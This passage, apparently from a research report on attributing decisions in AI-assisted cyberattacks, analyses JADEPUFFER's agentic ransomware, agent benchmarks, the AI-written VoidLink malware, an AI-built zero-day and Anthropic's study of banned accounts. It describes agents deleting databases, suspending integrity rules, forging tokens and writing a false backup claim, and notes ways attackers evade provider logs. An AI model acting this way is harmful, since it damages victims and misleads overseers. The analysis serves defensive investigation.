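This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence of diagnosis. The new account had both a simpler password and a different encoding method, so we cannot tell from its success which change fixed the problem. An attacker who was trying variations without diagnosing the fault might also have changed both. However, the agent also checked that the encoding software was available, which suggests that it suspected this fault.

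Clark gives three other examples. When a storage service replied in an unexpected format, the agent's next script could read that format. When a database rule blocked a deletion because other data depended on it, the agent suspended the rule. When a server rejected a forged login token, the agent stopped using forged tokens.

The agent abandoned an approach only in the last of these recoveries. Clark also reports that the agent was attacking the same service in several ways at once, so it could drop one without devising a new plan. In the other recoveries, including the 31-second one, the agent kept the same approach and fixed a step within it.

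Clark's examples also don't give a recovery rate. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, and he says the pattern recurred throughout the session, but calculating a rate would require counting all the failures, including those the agent never overcame. Clark said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that such agents readily go down wrong paths and try every way they can, so some of this agent's fixes could have come from trying many things.

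### The agent's written reasoning

The agent's code contained comments in ordinary English explaining its actions. One described certain databases as "high-ROI" (high return on investment) and gave this as the reason for deleting them. Clark argues that people don't annotate throwaway code this way, but language models do by default.

Comments like these can help investigators tell whether an agent is diagnosing a failure or just trying variations. If an agent writes down a suspected cause and then tests it, the next command should fit the explanation. But a comment may be wrong, or its content may not have originated with the agent. The same comment claimed that the data had already been backed up, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. Sysdig also could not see the agent's standing instructions, so the focus on return on investment may have come from the operator.

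Sysdig had better evidence that a language model was involved. It planted text that described the location of a resource in a way that an ordinary search program could not extract. The attacker read the text and went to the location. It is therefore unlikely that a simple script carried out the whole operation, though this does not show that the model planned the attack.

### The person behind the operation

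Sysdig's first report called the attack "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model. Clark later clarified that "a human still set up and pointed the operation", according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. A person provided the servers, chose the victim and supplied the database credentials. The first report had said that the origin of the credentials was unknown, but Clark said that someone had obtained them in an earlier break-in.

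The evidence of recovery still stands after the clarification, because an agent can fix its own mistakes even when someone else chose the target. But the clarification limits what that evidence can show about planning. The person chose the target and very probably the aim. The agent may have chosen the order of stages, but its instructions could have contained a playbook, and we can't tell without seeing them.

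The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* points out that neither the victim, the police nor another security company had confirmed the account, and that Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks. But Sysdig published exact times and pieces of the code, which let readers check its interpretation of the recovery. Anthropic published less than this about GTG-1002.

### What fast recovery rules out

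Recovery time is the time between a failure and the action that overcomes it. A short recovery time is good evidence that nobody was writing the fix by hand, but several explanations other than independent adaptation remain.

| Explanation | Could it produce a 31-second recovery? | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the error and writes new code | Hardly | The timing is usually enough |
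| A person pastes the error into a chatbot and runs its answer | Perhaps once, but not hundreds of times in a short period | The chatbot's logs |
| A script has a prepared alternative | Yes, usually within a second | The same fix appearing after unrelated errors |
| The scaffold sends every error back to the model and asks for a fix | Yes | The scaffold's code |
| The agent diagnoses the fault and decides to continue | Yes | A transcript, and different fixes that fit different errors |

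JADEPUFFER's recovery was too fast for a person working by hand and rather slow for a prepared script, which fits a model writing new code. It is much harder to tell from timing whether a person or the model decided that the failed step was still worth pursuing, because the model writes the fix in both cases.

Recovery times also cover only the failures the attacker overcame. An agent that fixes one fault in 31 seconds and never fixes the next nine has an average recovery time of 31 seconds, even though it recovered from only 10% of its faults.

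Longer gaps between attempts might mean that the agent is correcting specific failures. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that in a later JADEPUFFER attack, the agent failed to download a ransomware program and then wrote a series of scripts to copy it onto the host machine and run it. Clark lists seven versions over about five and a half minutes, most of them 22 to 63 seconds apart, and says each corrected a specific failure in the one before.

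The final version, which carried out the encryption, came 2 minutes 24 seconds after one that only rehearsed it. A person could have reviewed the rehearsal in that time and approved the real attack, as operators did in GTG-1002 in as little as two minutes. The agent could equally have been waiting for the rehearsal to finish. Clark reports no sign of an approval, but the fast recoveries earlier in the session don't rule one out here.

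He calls the switch from downloading the program to copying it a sign of an agent at work. It was a real change of approach, though possibly a poor one. The download had failed, and it is unclear from Clark's account how the program got there to be copied. If it wasn't there, the agent had misdiagnosed the failure and spent several quick revisions on the wrong problem.

### Agents that succeed at the first try

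Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests of agents on challenges from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report. The agents typically showed "first-try success" but failed to fix errors or change strategy when something went wrong. Liu and colleagues call this a significant limit on how reliably agents can work alone.

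The figures behind this finding probably come from the report's previous edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which describes the same pattern on the same benchmark. Agents could submit a flag up to three times per challenge, and 83 of the 90 successful solutions came on the first submission. The 2025 edition concludes that agents did not work by repeated trial and error.

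An agent usually knows when it has found the flag, so it could fail to break in forty-nine times, succeed on the fiftieth, and submit only the correct flag. The 83 solutions therefore show that agents rarely submitted a wrong flag before the right one, but not that their first attempt to break in succeeded.

An agent could also succeed at the first try because it has memorised a published solution. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists 71 cases of memorisation that *CTFusion* detected, and success was 29% lower after their removal. An agent that remembers a solution does not need to recover from errors, and may not know what to do if that solution fails.

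Liu and colleagues' tests on simulated networks provide better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first machine of a longer attack but could not move on to the next. They failed to use what they had found and lost track of the goal. Agents also failed to abandon unproductive approaches and got stuck examining machines that had no weakness. No model completed the full attack.

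Each model made five independent attempts at every challenge and passed if at least one succeeded. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass 41% of the time without learning anything. The scores therefore cannot show whether agents learned from one attempt to the next, and the researchers did not design them to. Any learning would have to occur within a single attempt, which could last up to 150 steps.

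The report's results on adapting to defences are also inconsistent. The text says that no model got past any of the three firewalls in the tests, but the results table lists a score of 0.333 for three models, which would mean that each got past one firewall.

### Later evidence of recovery

Other work from the same period also describes agents recovering poorly from failed approaches. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), an agent whose first approach failed sometimes identified the next weakness to try, but then wrote about irrelevant matters, such as the importance of hacking competitions, instead of trying it. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) lists deciding when to switch between attack paths among the tasks that current models struggled with.

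The problem persisted as of August 2026. *MazeRunner* describes a "depth-first trap", in which an agent that fails repeatedly at one task builds up a long record of those failures, and this record increasingly draws its attention to the same approach. The paper's examples are hand-picked to illustrate the design of its system, so they show that the trap exists but not how common it is. If it is common, more failures could make an agent less likely to try a different approach, and its learning rate could become negative.

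AISI's results on Zero Energy are strong evidence that the best models can now recover from errors. The two Astra models succeeded in every finished run, typically over many hours, and could hardly have done so without recovering. AISI also saw them test hypotheses and repair tools, which are forms of diagnosis.

Liu and colleagues tested models available by the end of January 2026, so their finding is out of date for the strongest models. It may still apply to weaker ones, including some that attackers can run without a company's safeguards. A 100% completion rate also does not show an agent's learning rate, because the agent could overcome its failures by learning from them or by having enough time to try everything.

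### Retry rules, memory and hints

The software around a model, called the scaffold, can make an agent look more adaptable than it is. Suppose one approach has a 2% chance of success per attempt and another has a 30% chance. If the scaffold switches to the second approach after three failures, the chance of success jumps on the fourth attempt. This would look like rapid learning by the model, even though the person who wrote the rule decided when to switch.

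The timing of switches between approaches can help to identify a rule that simply counts failures, because such a rule switches after the same number every time. An agent that responds to evidence should switch early when an error shows that an approach cannot work, and persist when the approach seems to be making progress.

*MazeRunner* describes a system that escapes the depth-first trap by using a shared store of tasks and clues to drop an approach and choose another when local adjustments keep failing. The agent carrying out the attack therefore does not have to detect that it is stuck. But if another model reads the clues and picks the new approach, a model is still making the decision.

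Instructions can have a similar effect. In their tests, Liu and colleagues instructed agents that got stuck to say so, analyse the reasons and propose a new strategy. An agent that did this was following an instruction to change strategy, though it still had to work out the new one. Running the same model without that instruction would show whether it changes strategy on its own.

Memory makes a learning rate harder to calculate. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) describes working notes in which an agent records its reasoning, its actions and their results during a run. These notes make later attempts depend on earlier ones, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k no longer gives the expected success rate, though it is still a useful baseline for an agent that learns nothing. The notes could help the agent diagnose why attempts failed, or merely keep it from repeating them, as with the program that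 crosses off passwords.

To test whether agents use error messages to diagnose failures, researchers could give one group of agents only a list of what they had already tried and another group the error messages as well. If the error messages made no difference, the agents were probably not using them for diagnosis.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), a separate model rewrites the attacking agent's workflow between rounds of testing. Scores could therefore improve even if the attacking agent never learned from a failure, because the separate model would be making the improvements.

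People can also step in between attempts. In the first JADEPUFFER attack, the agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the attacker could not have restored the data even if the victim had paid. The later attack used a proper ransomware program that kept the key recoverable. A person may well have made this fix, since Clark thinks the operator invested in better tools between the two attacks. Someone comparing the attacks could therefore wrongly credit the agent with the improvement.

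Liu and colleagues found that detailed guidance generally raised success rates, but some models succeeded with simple guidance after failing with a detailed write-up. They suggest that human solutions can limit a model's own exploration, though chance could also explain some of these cases. Whatever the reason, if the instructions change between attempts, the next success cannot be attributed to the agent alone.

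### Records needed to estimate a learning rate

Many benchmarks record only success or failure, which He and colleagues criticise because it can't distinguish better reasoning from adaptation to a particular test. Estimating a learning rate requires a record of each attempt:

| Record | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| A definition of an attempt | A command, a flag submission and a whole run give very different counts |
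| Every attempt, including failures | Successful recoveries alone give no rate |
| The target and whether anyone can breach it | Hard targets accumulate among those that remain |
| The target's condition at the start | An earlier agent may already have done part of the work |
| The exact error and what the agent did next | These show whether it repeated, varied, diagnosed or abandoned |
| What the agent could remember | Notes from earlier attempts change the chance of success |
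| The prompts, the scaffold's code and any changes to them | A retry rule can look like a decision by the agent |
| The time and content of every human message | A hint can look like learning |
| The reason for stopping | The agent, the budget, a person or a fault may have ended the attempt |

A budget can hide the cause of a failure, so the reason an agent stopped needs particular care. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* found that its agents' logs recorded only basic reasons, such as running out of rounds or exceeding the amount of text the model could hold, so it added more specific categories. An agent that runs out of rounds while testing a promising new idea has failed for a very different reason from one that has sent the same command eighty times.

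When classifying an agent's responses to failures, a person who knows that the agent eventually succeeded may mistake a lucky change for a diagnosis. Two people should therefore classify the responses independently, without knowing how the run ended. They should also read each error message before the agent's explanation of it, so that a confident comment in the code does not bias their judgment.

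## Programming languages, security tools and attack techniques

Investigators usually have some code, traces of the tools that ran, and a list of the techniques they recognise, rather than a complete record of an attacker's attempts. They have long used such evidence to judge how skilled an attacker is, but AI has made it less reliable for that purpose. It was never very useful for determining who planned the attack.

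### What difficult code used to show

A programming language is low-level if it makes the programmer manage details of the machine that other languages handle automatically. In Python, a high-level language, a programmer can create a list of names in one line without thinking about where the computer stores it. In C, the programmer may have to reserve enough memory for the list, keep track of its address and release the memory afterwards. A mistake in any of these steps can crash the program or create a security vulnerability.

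Attackers accept the extra work because low-level code can reach parts of a computer that ordinary programs can't. The most protected part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and every running program. Some rootkits (malicious programs that hide an attacker's presence) run inside the kernel, where one mistake can crash the whole machine. An investigator who found a working kernel rootkit could therefore reasonably conclude that a skilled person had written it.

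That conclusion depends on experts producing such code much more often than novices do. Suppose that novices outnumber experts ten to one, and that without AI, 50% of experts who tried could write a working rootkit but only 1% of novices could. Experts would then write 83% of the working rootkits. If AI raised the success rates to 75% and 25%, experts would write only 23% of them. These figures are invented, but they show how AI could make a working rootkit a much weaker sign that its author is an expert.

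A rare language is weak evidence too. In *APT36*, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues describe a Pakistan-based group of that name that mainly targets the Indian government. It used malware in Nim, Zig and Crystal, which few programmers know, as well as in more familiar languages. Learning a new language once took attackers considerable time, but a model can now translate a program from a language they already know. The group also had reason to prefer rare languages regardless of skill, because security products recognise malware written in them less well.

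Much of this malware was poorly made. One program for stealing browser passwords still had a placeholder where the attackers' address should have been, so it could never send them anything. The use of a rare language doesn't prove that AI wrote the code. The group had used one of its programs written in Crystal before this campaign, and Schipor and colleagues count it among the reliable tools that people had checked.

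### VoidLink

The clearest example of investigators misjudging difficult code is VoidLink, a set of programs for controlling Linux machines after a break-in, especially in the cloud. *Unveiling VoidLink*, published on 13 January 2026 by Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, described a main program written in Zig, several kinds of rootkit and 37 plugins for tasks such as stealing passwords. It concluded that the developers had "a high level of technical expertise", citing their command of Zig, C and Go and their knowledge of operating systems.

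A week later, in *VoidLink* (2026), Check Point Research gave a very different account. It now believed that AI had written almost all of VoidLink, probably under the direction of one person. The developer had left a folder on a server open to the internet, and it contained the source code, planning documents and files from TRAE SOLO, an AI programming assistant.

The files allowed the researchers to reconstruct how the work had gone:

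1. In late November 2025, the developer gave the assistant a description of the system and apparently a small amount of existing code. The instructions told it to produce a design and a plan, and not to write any code yet.
2. The model planned the project for three teams, one each for Zig, C and Go, with schedules, coding rules and tests. The teams almost certainly never existed.
3. The agent wrote the code one stage at a time. Each stage ended with a working version that the developer could test before revising the plan for the next.

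By 4 December, a week after the date on the earliest plan, VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. That is about 12,600 lines a day, far more than one person could write by hand. Check Point Research compares the developer to a product owner, the person on a software team who decides what the product should do and checks the results.

The evidence that AI wrote VoidLink is strong. The assistant's files preserved some of the developer's instructions, and the code closely followed the rules in the planning documents. When the researchers gave those documents to a model in the same programming tool, the model began to produce similar code. This test alone shows only that a model could have written VoidLink from the plans, but the leaked files make it very likely that one did.

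### How much speed and skill the model added

A model wrote the 30-week schedule in the VoidLink documents, and nobody measured how long the developer would have taken without AI. The schedule therefore doesn't establish that AI made the developer thirty times as fast.

The starting point is also uncertain. Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, found victims of VoidLink dating back to September 2025, two months before the project supposedly began. Talos suggests that the leaked plans were for version 2.0 and that the earlier victims had version 1.0. If so, the developer already had a working product in September, and the week in November was a rewrite. Check Point Research says that the original code was minimal and that the AI replaced all of it, but a developer can learn which designs work even from discarded code. A large speed-up is still plausible, though probably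 smaller than the schedule suggests.

It is harder to tell whether AI also provided capability uplift. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) credits the developer with deep security knowledge and disciplined work habits. Such a person might have done the same work without AI, given enough time, in which case AI provided only speed.

Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* leans towards capability uplift. Elastic's researchers obtained a separate collection of the rootkit's source code, including ten successive versions of a component that hides network connections. They think that a person set the requirements and tested each version on real machines, while a model wrote the code and fixed the faults. If they are right, someone who understands what a rootkit must do but can't write kernel code could now produce one.

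The files fit either an expert in a hurry or a novice with a good grasp of the concepts, because either would have tested the code and asked for fixes. Code that the developer wrote before AI assistants existed would help show which is right. Such code may exist, since Cisco Talos believes with medium confidence that the group using VoidLink has been active since at least 2019.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls VoidLink an outlier. It says most AI-assisted malware is inconsistent and needs human refinement, and that less skilled attackers often can't recognise a model's mistakes. For example, two ransomware families share encryption flaws that came from the same AI-generated templates. If this is right, complex code that works reliably is still some evidence of a skilled person, though weaker than before.

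### Signs that AI wrote the code

Check Point Research says that the AI's involvement in VoidLink was invisible until the developer's security failure exposed it, and recommends that analysts consider possible AI involvement from the start. Others found signs of AI use in the code. In *VoidLink*, Downing reports that the finished program contained labels such as "Phase X:" and unusually detailed logging messages. Sysdig found stock passages typical of a language model alongside technical comments in Chinese. Elastic Security Labs noticed comments that explained very simple steps, including one that read "XOR decryption" above a three-line decryption loop.

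These signs may be easier to see once someone knows who or what wrote the program. Elastic's researchers had read Check Point's second report, and they had source code with its original comments, which a finished program usually lacks. A fair test would give analysts a mix of human-written and AI-written programs, without telling them who or what wrote each one, and count how often they mistake a tidy human programmer's work for a model's.

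Until someone does this, such signs are reasonable evidence that AI helped, but their absence is very weak evidence that it didn't. AI can also make code from different attackers look alike, as CSIS points out, so investigators may lose the stylistic clues that once helped them identify a particular programmer.

### AI-written code in attacks that people ran

Even conclusive evidence that AI wrote a program leaves open who directed the attack that used it. Cisco Talos investigated a group that used VoidLink in real networks and concluded that it did not seem to use AI tools during the intrusions. The group got in with passwords it already had or through a known type of software flaw, installed VoidLink, and searched for more targets with an ordinary scanner. (Cisco Talos cannot rule out that this was an authorised security exercise, because VoidLink has features for supervising and auditing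 its users.)

With VoidLink, then, AI probably wrote most of a very capable program and people ran the operation. The same is true of APT36. Schipor and colleagues say that the group's hacking remained "a manual effort" even though it was producing new AI-written malware every day. One of the attackers' commands they recovered contained a typing error, which suggests that a person typed it.

When the model designed VoidLink, it planned a software project, dividing the programming into stages and deciding what each imaginary team would build. Whoever used the software would still have to choose the aim of any attack, the victims and the order of the steps in the intrusion.

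VoidLink follows rules written into its code before it reaches the victim, but it can also appear to plan once it is running. It checks which security products a machine has, calculates a risk score, and slows its scanning where the risk of detection is high. In a log, this would look like an attacker adapting to what it finds, but the program isn't making its own decisions, even if an AI model wrote the rules.

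A more useful clue in the code is whether the program consults a model while it runs. LAMEHUG, malware from a Russian state group, consults one to gather information, but CSIS reports that it uses predefined prompts, so people had already decided what to ask. PROMPTSPY, an Android program, gives the model more to decide. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the program sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and where to perform it. Gemini chooses each action but not the goal, so this is mostly tactical execution.

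### The zero-day exploit

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is code that uses a flaw. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit was a Python script to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers through a web browser. The attacker still needed a valid username and password.

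The script mattered because it exploited a flaw that nobody had reported before. It was written in Python, one of the easiest languages to learn, so anyone who used low-level code as the sign of a serious attacker would have ignored it.

Google's researchers had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though they did not believe that the attacker had used Gemini. They inferred AI's involvement from the script itself, and each clue they mention has another possible explanation.

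| Clue | Why it suggests AI | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Many explanatory notes in the code | Models tend to explain their code | The author meant to share or sell the script |
| An invented severity score | Models often make up plausible details | A person made up the score to impress a buyer |
| Textbook layout and detailed help menus | Models learn from a lot of code like this | A careful programmer, or one who had a model tidy up their own script |
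| A contradiction in the program's logic | Models are good at spotting these, while many automated tools look for crashes | A person read the code closely |

The clues in the first three rows make a good case that a model wrote the script, because a person is unlikely to have left all of them. But they are hardly evidence of who found the flaw, since someone could have found it by reading the code and then asked a model to write the exploit. Only the last row bears directly on the discovery, and people found flaws of this kind long before language models existed. The case that a model also found the flaw is therefore weaker, and the attacker's conversations with the model would best settle the question.

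Neither finding is evidence that AI directed an attack. Google says that established criminals planned a mass exploitation campaign together, so people had set the aim. Google's researchers reported the flaw to the software's maker, which may have prevented the campaign. If no attack took place, nobody chose a route or changed course during one, so there are no such decisions to attribute to a model.

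### Common and rare tools

Investigators can make the same mistake with tools as with programming languages. A specialised tool that few groups own once suggested an attacker with the skill to build it or the money to buy it, while common tools suggested an ordinary criminal.

GTG-1002 would have looked ordinary by this standard, because it relied mostly on open-source tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study by Anthropic researchers (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hundreds of security tools. Anyone can download these tools, so a victim who identified only the tools would have had little sign that Claude was doing most of the tactical work.

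Common tools aren't evidence of AI use either. Most attackers use them because they are free and they work. CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* describes an attacker who breached 600 firewalls and also used open-source tools inside the victims' networks. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which investigated the attacker, concluded that their advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". It based this on the attacker giving up on well-defended networks and moving on to easier ones. The tools don't show whether a person or a model decided to give up on those networks.

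Rare tools may soon be no more useful than common ones for telling whether a person or an AI directed an attack. APT36 produces new malware daily, so its victims may well face programs that no one has seen before, most of them mediocre. VoidLink can already build some plugins on request for a particular machine. Cisco Talos expects attackers to go further and have an AI agent write a new tool while the human operator continues exploring the network. The victim would then find a unique tool even though a person was still directing the intrusion.

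The table compares who wrote the code and who directed the attack in four of these cases.

| Case | Who wrote the code | Who directed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VoidLink | Almost entirely AI | People, as far as Cisco Talos could tell |
| APT36 | Largely AI, with some older tools | People |
| The zero-day exploit | Probably AI | People planned a campaign that may never have begun |
| GTG-1002 | Mostly the human developers of open-source tools | People chose the targets, while Claude and the scaffold handled much of the rest |

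Of the four cases, GTG-1002 used the least AI-written code, as far as anyone knows, yet gave AI the largest role in running the attack. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the share of code written by AI is not a reliable measure of how much of the attack AI directed.

Some open-source tools are AI agents, and finding one is evidence that a model could have been making decisions. With any other tool, investigators need to know what prompted each use. If a scan revealed an unusual service and the next command made sense only for that service, a person or program had read the result.

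### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The largest published collection of attack techniques used with AI comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched the techniques it described to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

ATT&CK mainly classifies attacks by tactics, which are an attacker's immediate purposes, such as getting in, stealing passwords or avoiding detection, and by techniques, which are ways to achieve them. The study's 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The most common uses of AI came early in an attack or served to hide it. For example, 560 accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and 84% used it for at least one technique to avoid detection.

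54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues take such figures as a sign that attackers seldom use models for real-time decisions once they are inside. But most of the accounts may never have got inside a network. If only 150 had, for example, the 54 would be 36% of those that could have moved further.

Whether an attacker uses AI for lateral movement also doesn't show whether the AI is making decisions. An attacker who asks Claude for the exact command to connect to a second machine is using AI for lateral movement, but has already decided where to go. A model that chooses which of a company's 200 websites to examine first is making a decision during reconnaissance, before any lateral movement.

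Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also found that attackers' skill had little to do with how many techniques they used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, comparable to dozens of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

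### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for how threatening the attacker was, how much the model contributed to the harm the attacker wanted, and how much damage the attack did or could have done.

Many traditional formulas multiply such factors, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Suppose each part of the score is worth up to about 33 points, and an attacker gets 25 for clear criminal intent, 30 for working malware that the model wrote, and 0 for damage because there is no known victim. Multiplying these gives a risk of zero, while adding them gives 55. Addition is better for a company that wants to stop attackers before they find a victim. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

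Adding the points also means that very different cases can get the same total. A dangerous state group (30 points) that did serious damage (25) with no useful help from the model (0) would also score 55. A high total therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI helped much, and it is even weaker evidence that AI made the decisions.

Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score of 100 to the way the group used AI to link many stages of an attack. But a state-backed group that broke into government agencies would have scored highly for threat and damage even if people had done everything by hand. The group presumably also got full marks for the model's contribution, but Claude could have contributed that much by doing an enormous amount of work under close direction.

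### What the correlations show

The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with its risk score, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with risk. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if there is no such relationship, and negative if one falls as the other rises. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so about 7% of the variation in risk goes with the number of techniques (0.27²) and about 8% with skill.

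Skill was originally part of the risk score, so some correlation between the two was inevitable. Guru and colleagues therefore removed skill from the score before calculating the figure of 0.28. Removing it hardly changed the ranking of the accounts. The top six stayed in the same order, and the rankings with and without skill had a correlation of 0.96.

They describe no similar check for lateral movement, which they call the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. The 54 accounts that used it had an average score of 56.4, 10.5 points higher than the average for the other accounts. But lateral movement is also one of the most heavily weighted activities in the scoring, so part of that gap comes from the scoring itself. If using it automatically added 6 points to an account's score, only the remaining 4.5 points would reflect other differences between the accounts. Recalculating the scores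 without points for lateral movement would show how much of the gap remains.

The selection of accounts also affects the results. The 832 are some of those that Anthropic banned that year, and the researchers chose them because their records were detailed enough to identify the techniques used. Accounts with long, varied activity were probably more likely to be included than those with only a few requests. The sample excludes attackers whom Anthropic never detected or who used another company's model.

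This could make skill and breadth look less important than they are. If unskilled attackers who pose little risk are rarely investigated, the link between skill and risk will be weaker in the remaining accounts than among attackers in general. In the same way, height may barely predict who scores most among professional basketball players, even though it strongly affects who becomes a professional. The opposite is also possible, because the most skilled attackers may be the best at avoiding detection. The figures of 0.27 and 0.28 describe these 832 accounts and could be quite different for all attackers who use AI.

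The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were using AI more inside networks, citing an 8.9% rise in its use to find user accounts on a victim's system. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Comparing similar accounts from both halves of the year, using the same detection methods, would help separate these two explanations.

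About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, many probably just to write programs, so its use is a poor way to identify attackers who have handed the planning to AI. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic tools had similar risk scores. The score doesn't measure the model's freedom separately, so the three groups may have given it different amounts of freedom.

### What a list of techniques leaves out

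ATT&CK has no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack, changes direction in response to what it finds or acts without human approval. Guru and colleagues consider this the catalogue's main gap because they think these behaviours distinguish the most dangerous attackers. All 13,873 of their observations fitted existing categories, so they could not have found the gap by looking for observations that didn't fit.

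One problem is that a list of techniques doesn't show the order in which the attacker used them. Three techniques can occur in six orders, and ten can occur in more than 3.6 million. Many of those orders make no sense, since an attacker can't copy files from a machine before reaching it, but many plausible ones remain. An attacker who steals passwords and then explores the network may have a different plan from one who explores first, even though both produce the same list.

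Adding the time of each step would show the order of the steps but not who chose it. Suppose an attacker scans a network, finds a database, steals a password and copies the data. A person could have typed every command, a script could have run all four steps, or an AI agent could have chosen each step after seeing the result of the last. All three attacks would use the same techniques in the same order.

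Anthropic is discussing possible changes to the catalogue with MITRE. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that span the existing tactics and cover agentic and autonomous behaviour. These would give investigators a shared vocabulary, but analysts would still have to decide when each category applied. If they assigned "AI orchestration" to every attack that was fast or used Claude Code, they would again be confusing automation with autonomy.

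A more useful entry would record whether a person, a fixed program or a model chose each step. "Unknown" should be an option, and investigators with only the victim's records would probably need it often. Anthropic could fill in much more for the accounts in its study, because it can see what the attackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did.

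## What different records of an attack can show

Unlike Anthropic, a company that has suffered a break-in has no record of what the attacker asked the model to do. In the company's records, an agent following a detailed playbook may look the same as one working out its own plan. How independently the AI seems to have acted therefore depends partly on whose records investigators can read.

The model's provider, the company that runs it, logs users' requests and the model's answers. The victim has logs of logins, commands and network traffic. The attacker's server may hold code, instructions and lists of targets, and attackers sometimes leave these servers open to the internet. A transcript is the full record of an agent's instructions, outputs, tool calls and results.

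| Decision | Provider's logs | Victim's logs | Attacker's server | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | Whatever aim the attacker stated, true or false | A guess from what the attacker took | Often in notes and instruction files | The aim that the agent received |
| The target | Names in the requests | Only that this victim was hit | Target lists and exclusions | Whether the agent received the target or picked it |
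| The order of stages | For work sent to this model | The order on this network, but not who chose it | Any order fixed in code or playbooks | The order, and whether the instructions contained it |
| When to change course | If the failure went back to this model | The failure and the next action | Retry rules and any saved logs | The failure, the next action and the stated reason |
| When to stop | Unclear, since the attacker may have switched models | The last action, but not the reason | Sometimes in status files | For this run only |
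| **Main gap** | Other models and offline planning | The instructions | Whether the code ran as written | Decisions before the run or by other agents |

To judge whether a decision was the model's own, investigators need to know the model's instructions, its scaffold and what it had found. The provider's logs contain the instructions, the attacker's server contains the scaffold, and the victim's logs contain much of what the agent could have found. A transcript covers the instructions and findings but may leave out the scaffold's code. Investigators therefore usually need at least two kinds of record, but most published cases rely mainly on one.

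### The model provider's logs

Anthropic described GTG-1002 from its position as the AI provider. Its logs could show what the operators asked the AI to do, which no victim could have seen, and what they pretended to be doing.

An attacker who uses several models leaves part of the record with each company. Help Net Security describes an espionage group with links to China that used a program called CC Switch to ask Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex for exploit scripts, deceptive emails and help with errors. Suppose such a group worked out its whole plan with Gemini and then gave Claude the finished steps one at a time. From its own logs, Anthropic would see precise instructions and reasonably conclude that a person was planning the attack. Google's logs would show Gemini planning it, but Google might not know whether anybody carried it out.

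The logs also omit whatever the attacker decided without a model. An attacker who asks a model to "carry on with the next company" may already have a list of companies on paper, even though the request seems to let the model choose.

Stolen accounts make it harder to tell who sent a request. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into cloud systems to use the victim's paid access to models. In one, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about a day, an average of more than ten per second. Underground shops resell such access. If ten customers of a shop share one stolen account, the provider may see what looks like one attacker working around the clock on ten things at once. A customer who spreads requests across ten accounts would look like ten minor offenders.

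Attackers who download an open-weight model and run it themselves leave no logs with an AI provider. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group, of running such models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The owners of those systems might still have some trace of the prompts. As more attackers run their own models, the cases that providers describe will become less typical of all attacks.

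### ARTEX in victims' logs

Much of the recent evidence from victims is about ARTEX, a free framework for testing a network's security with AI agents. A user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, and by November Microsoft had seen six state-backed or criminal groups using it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

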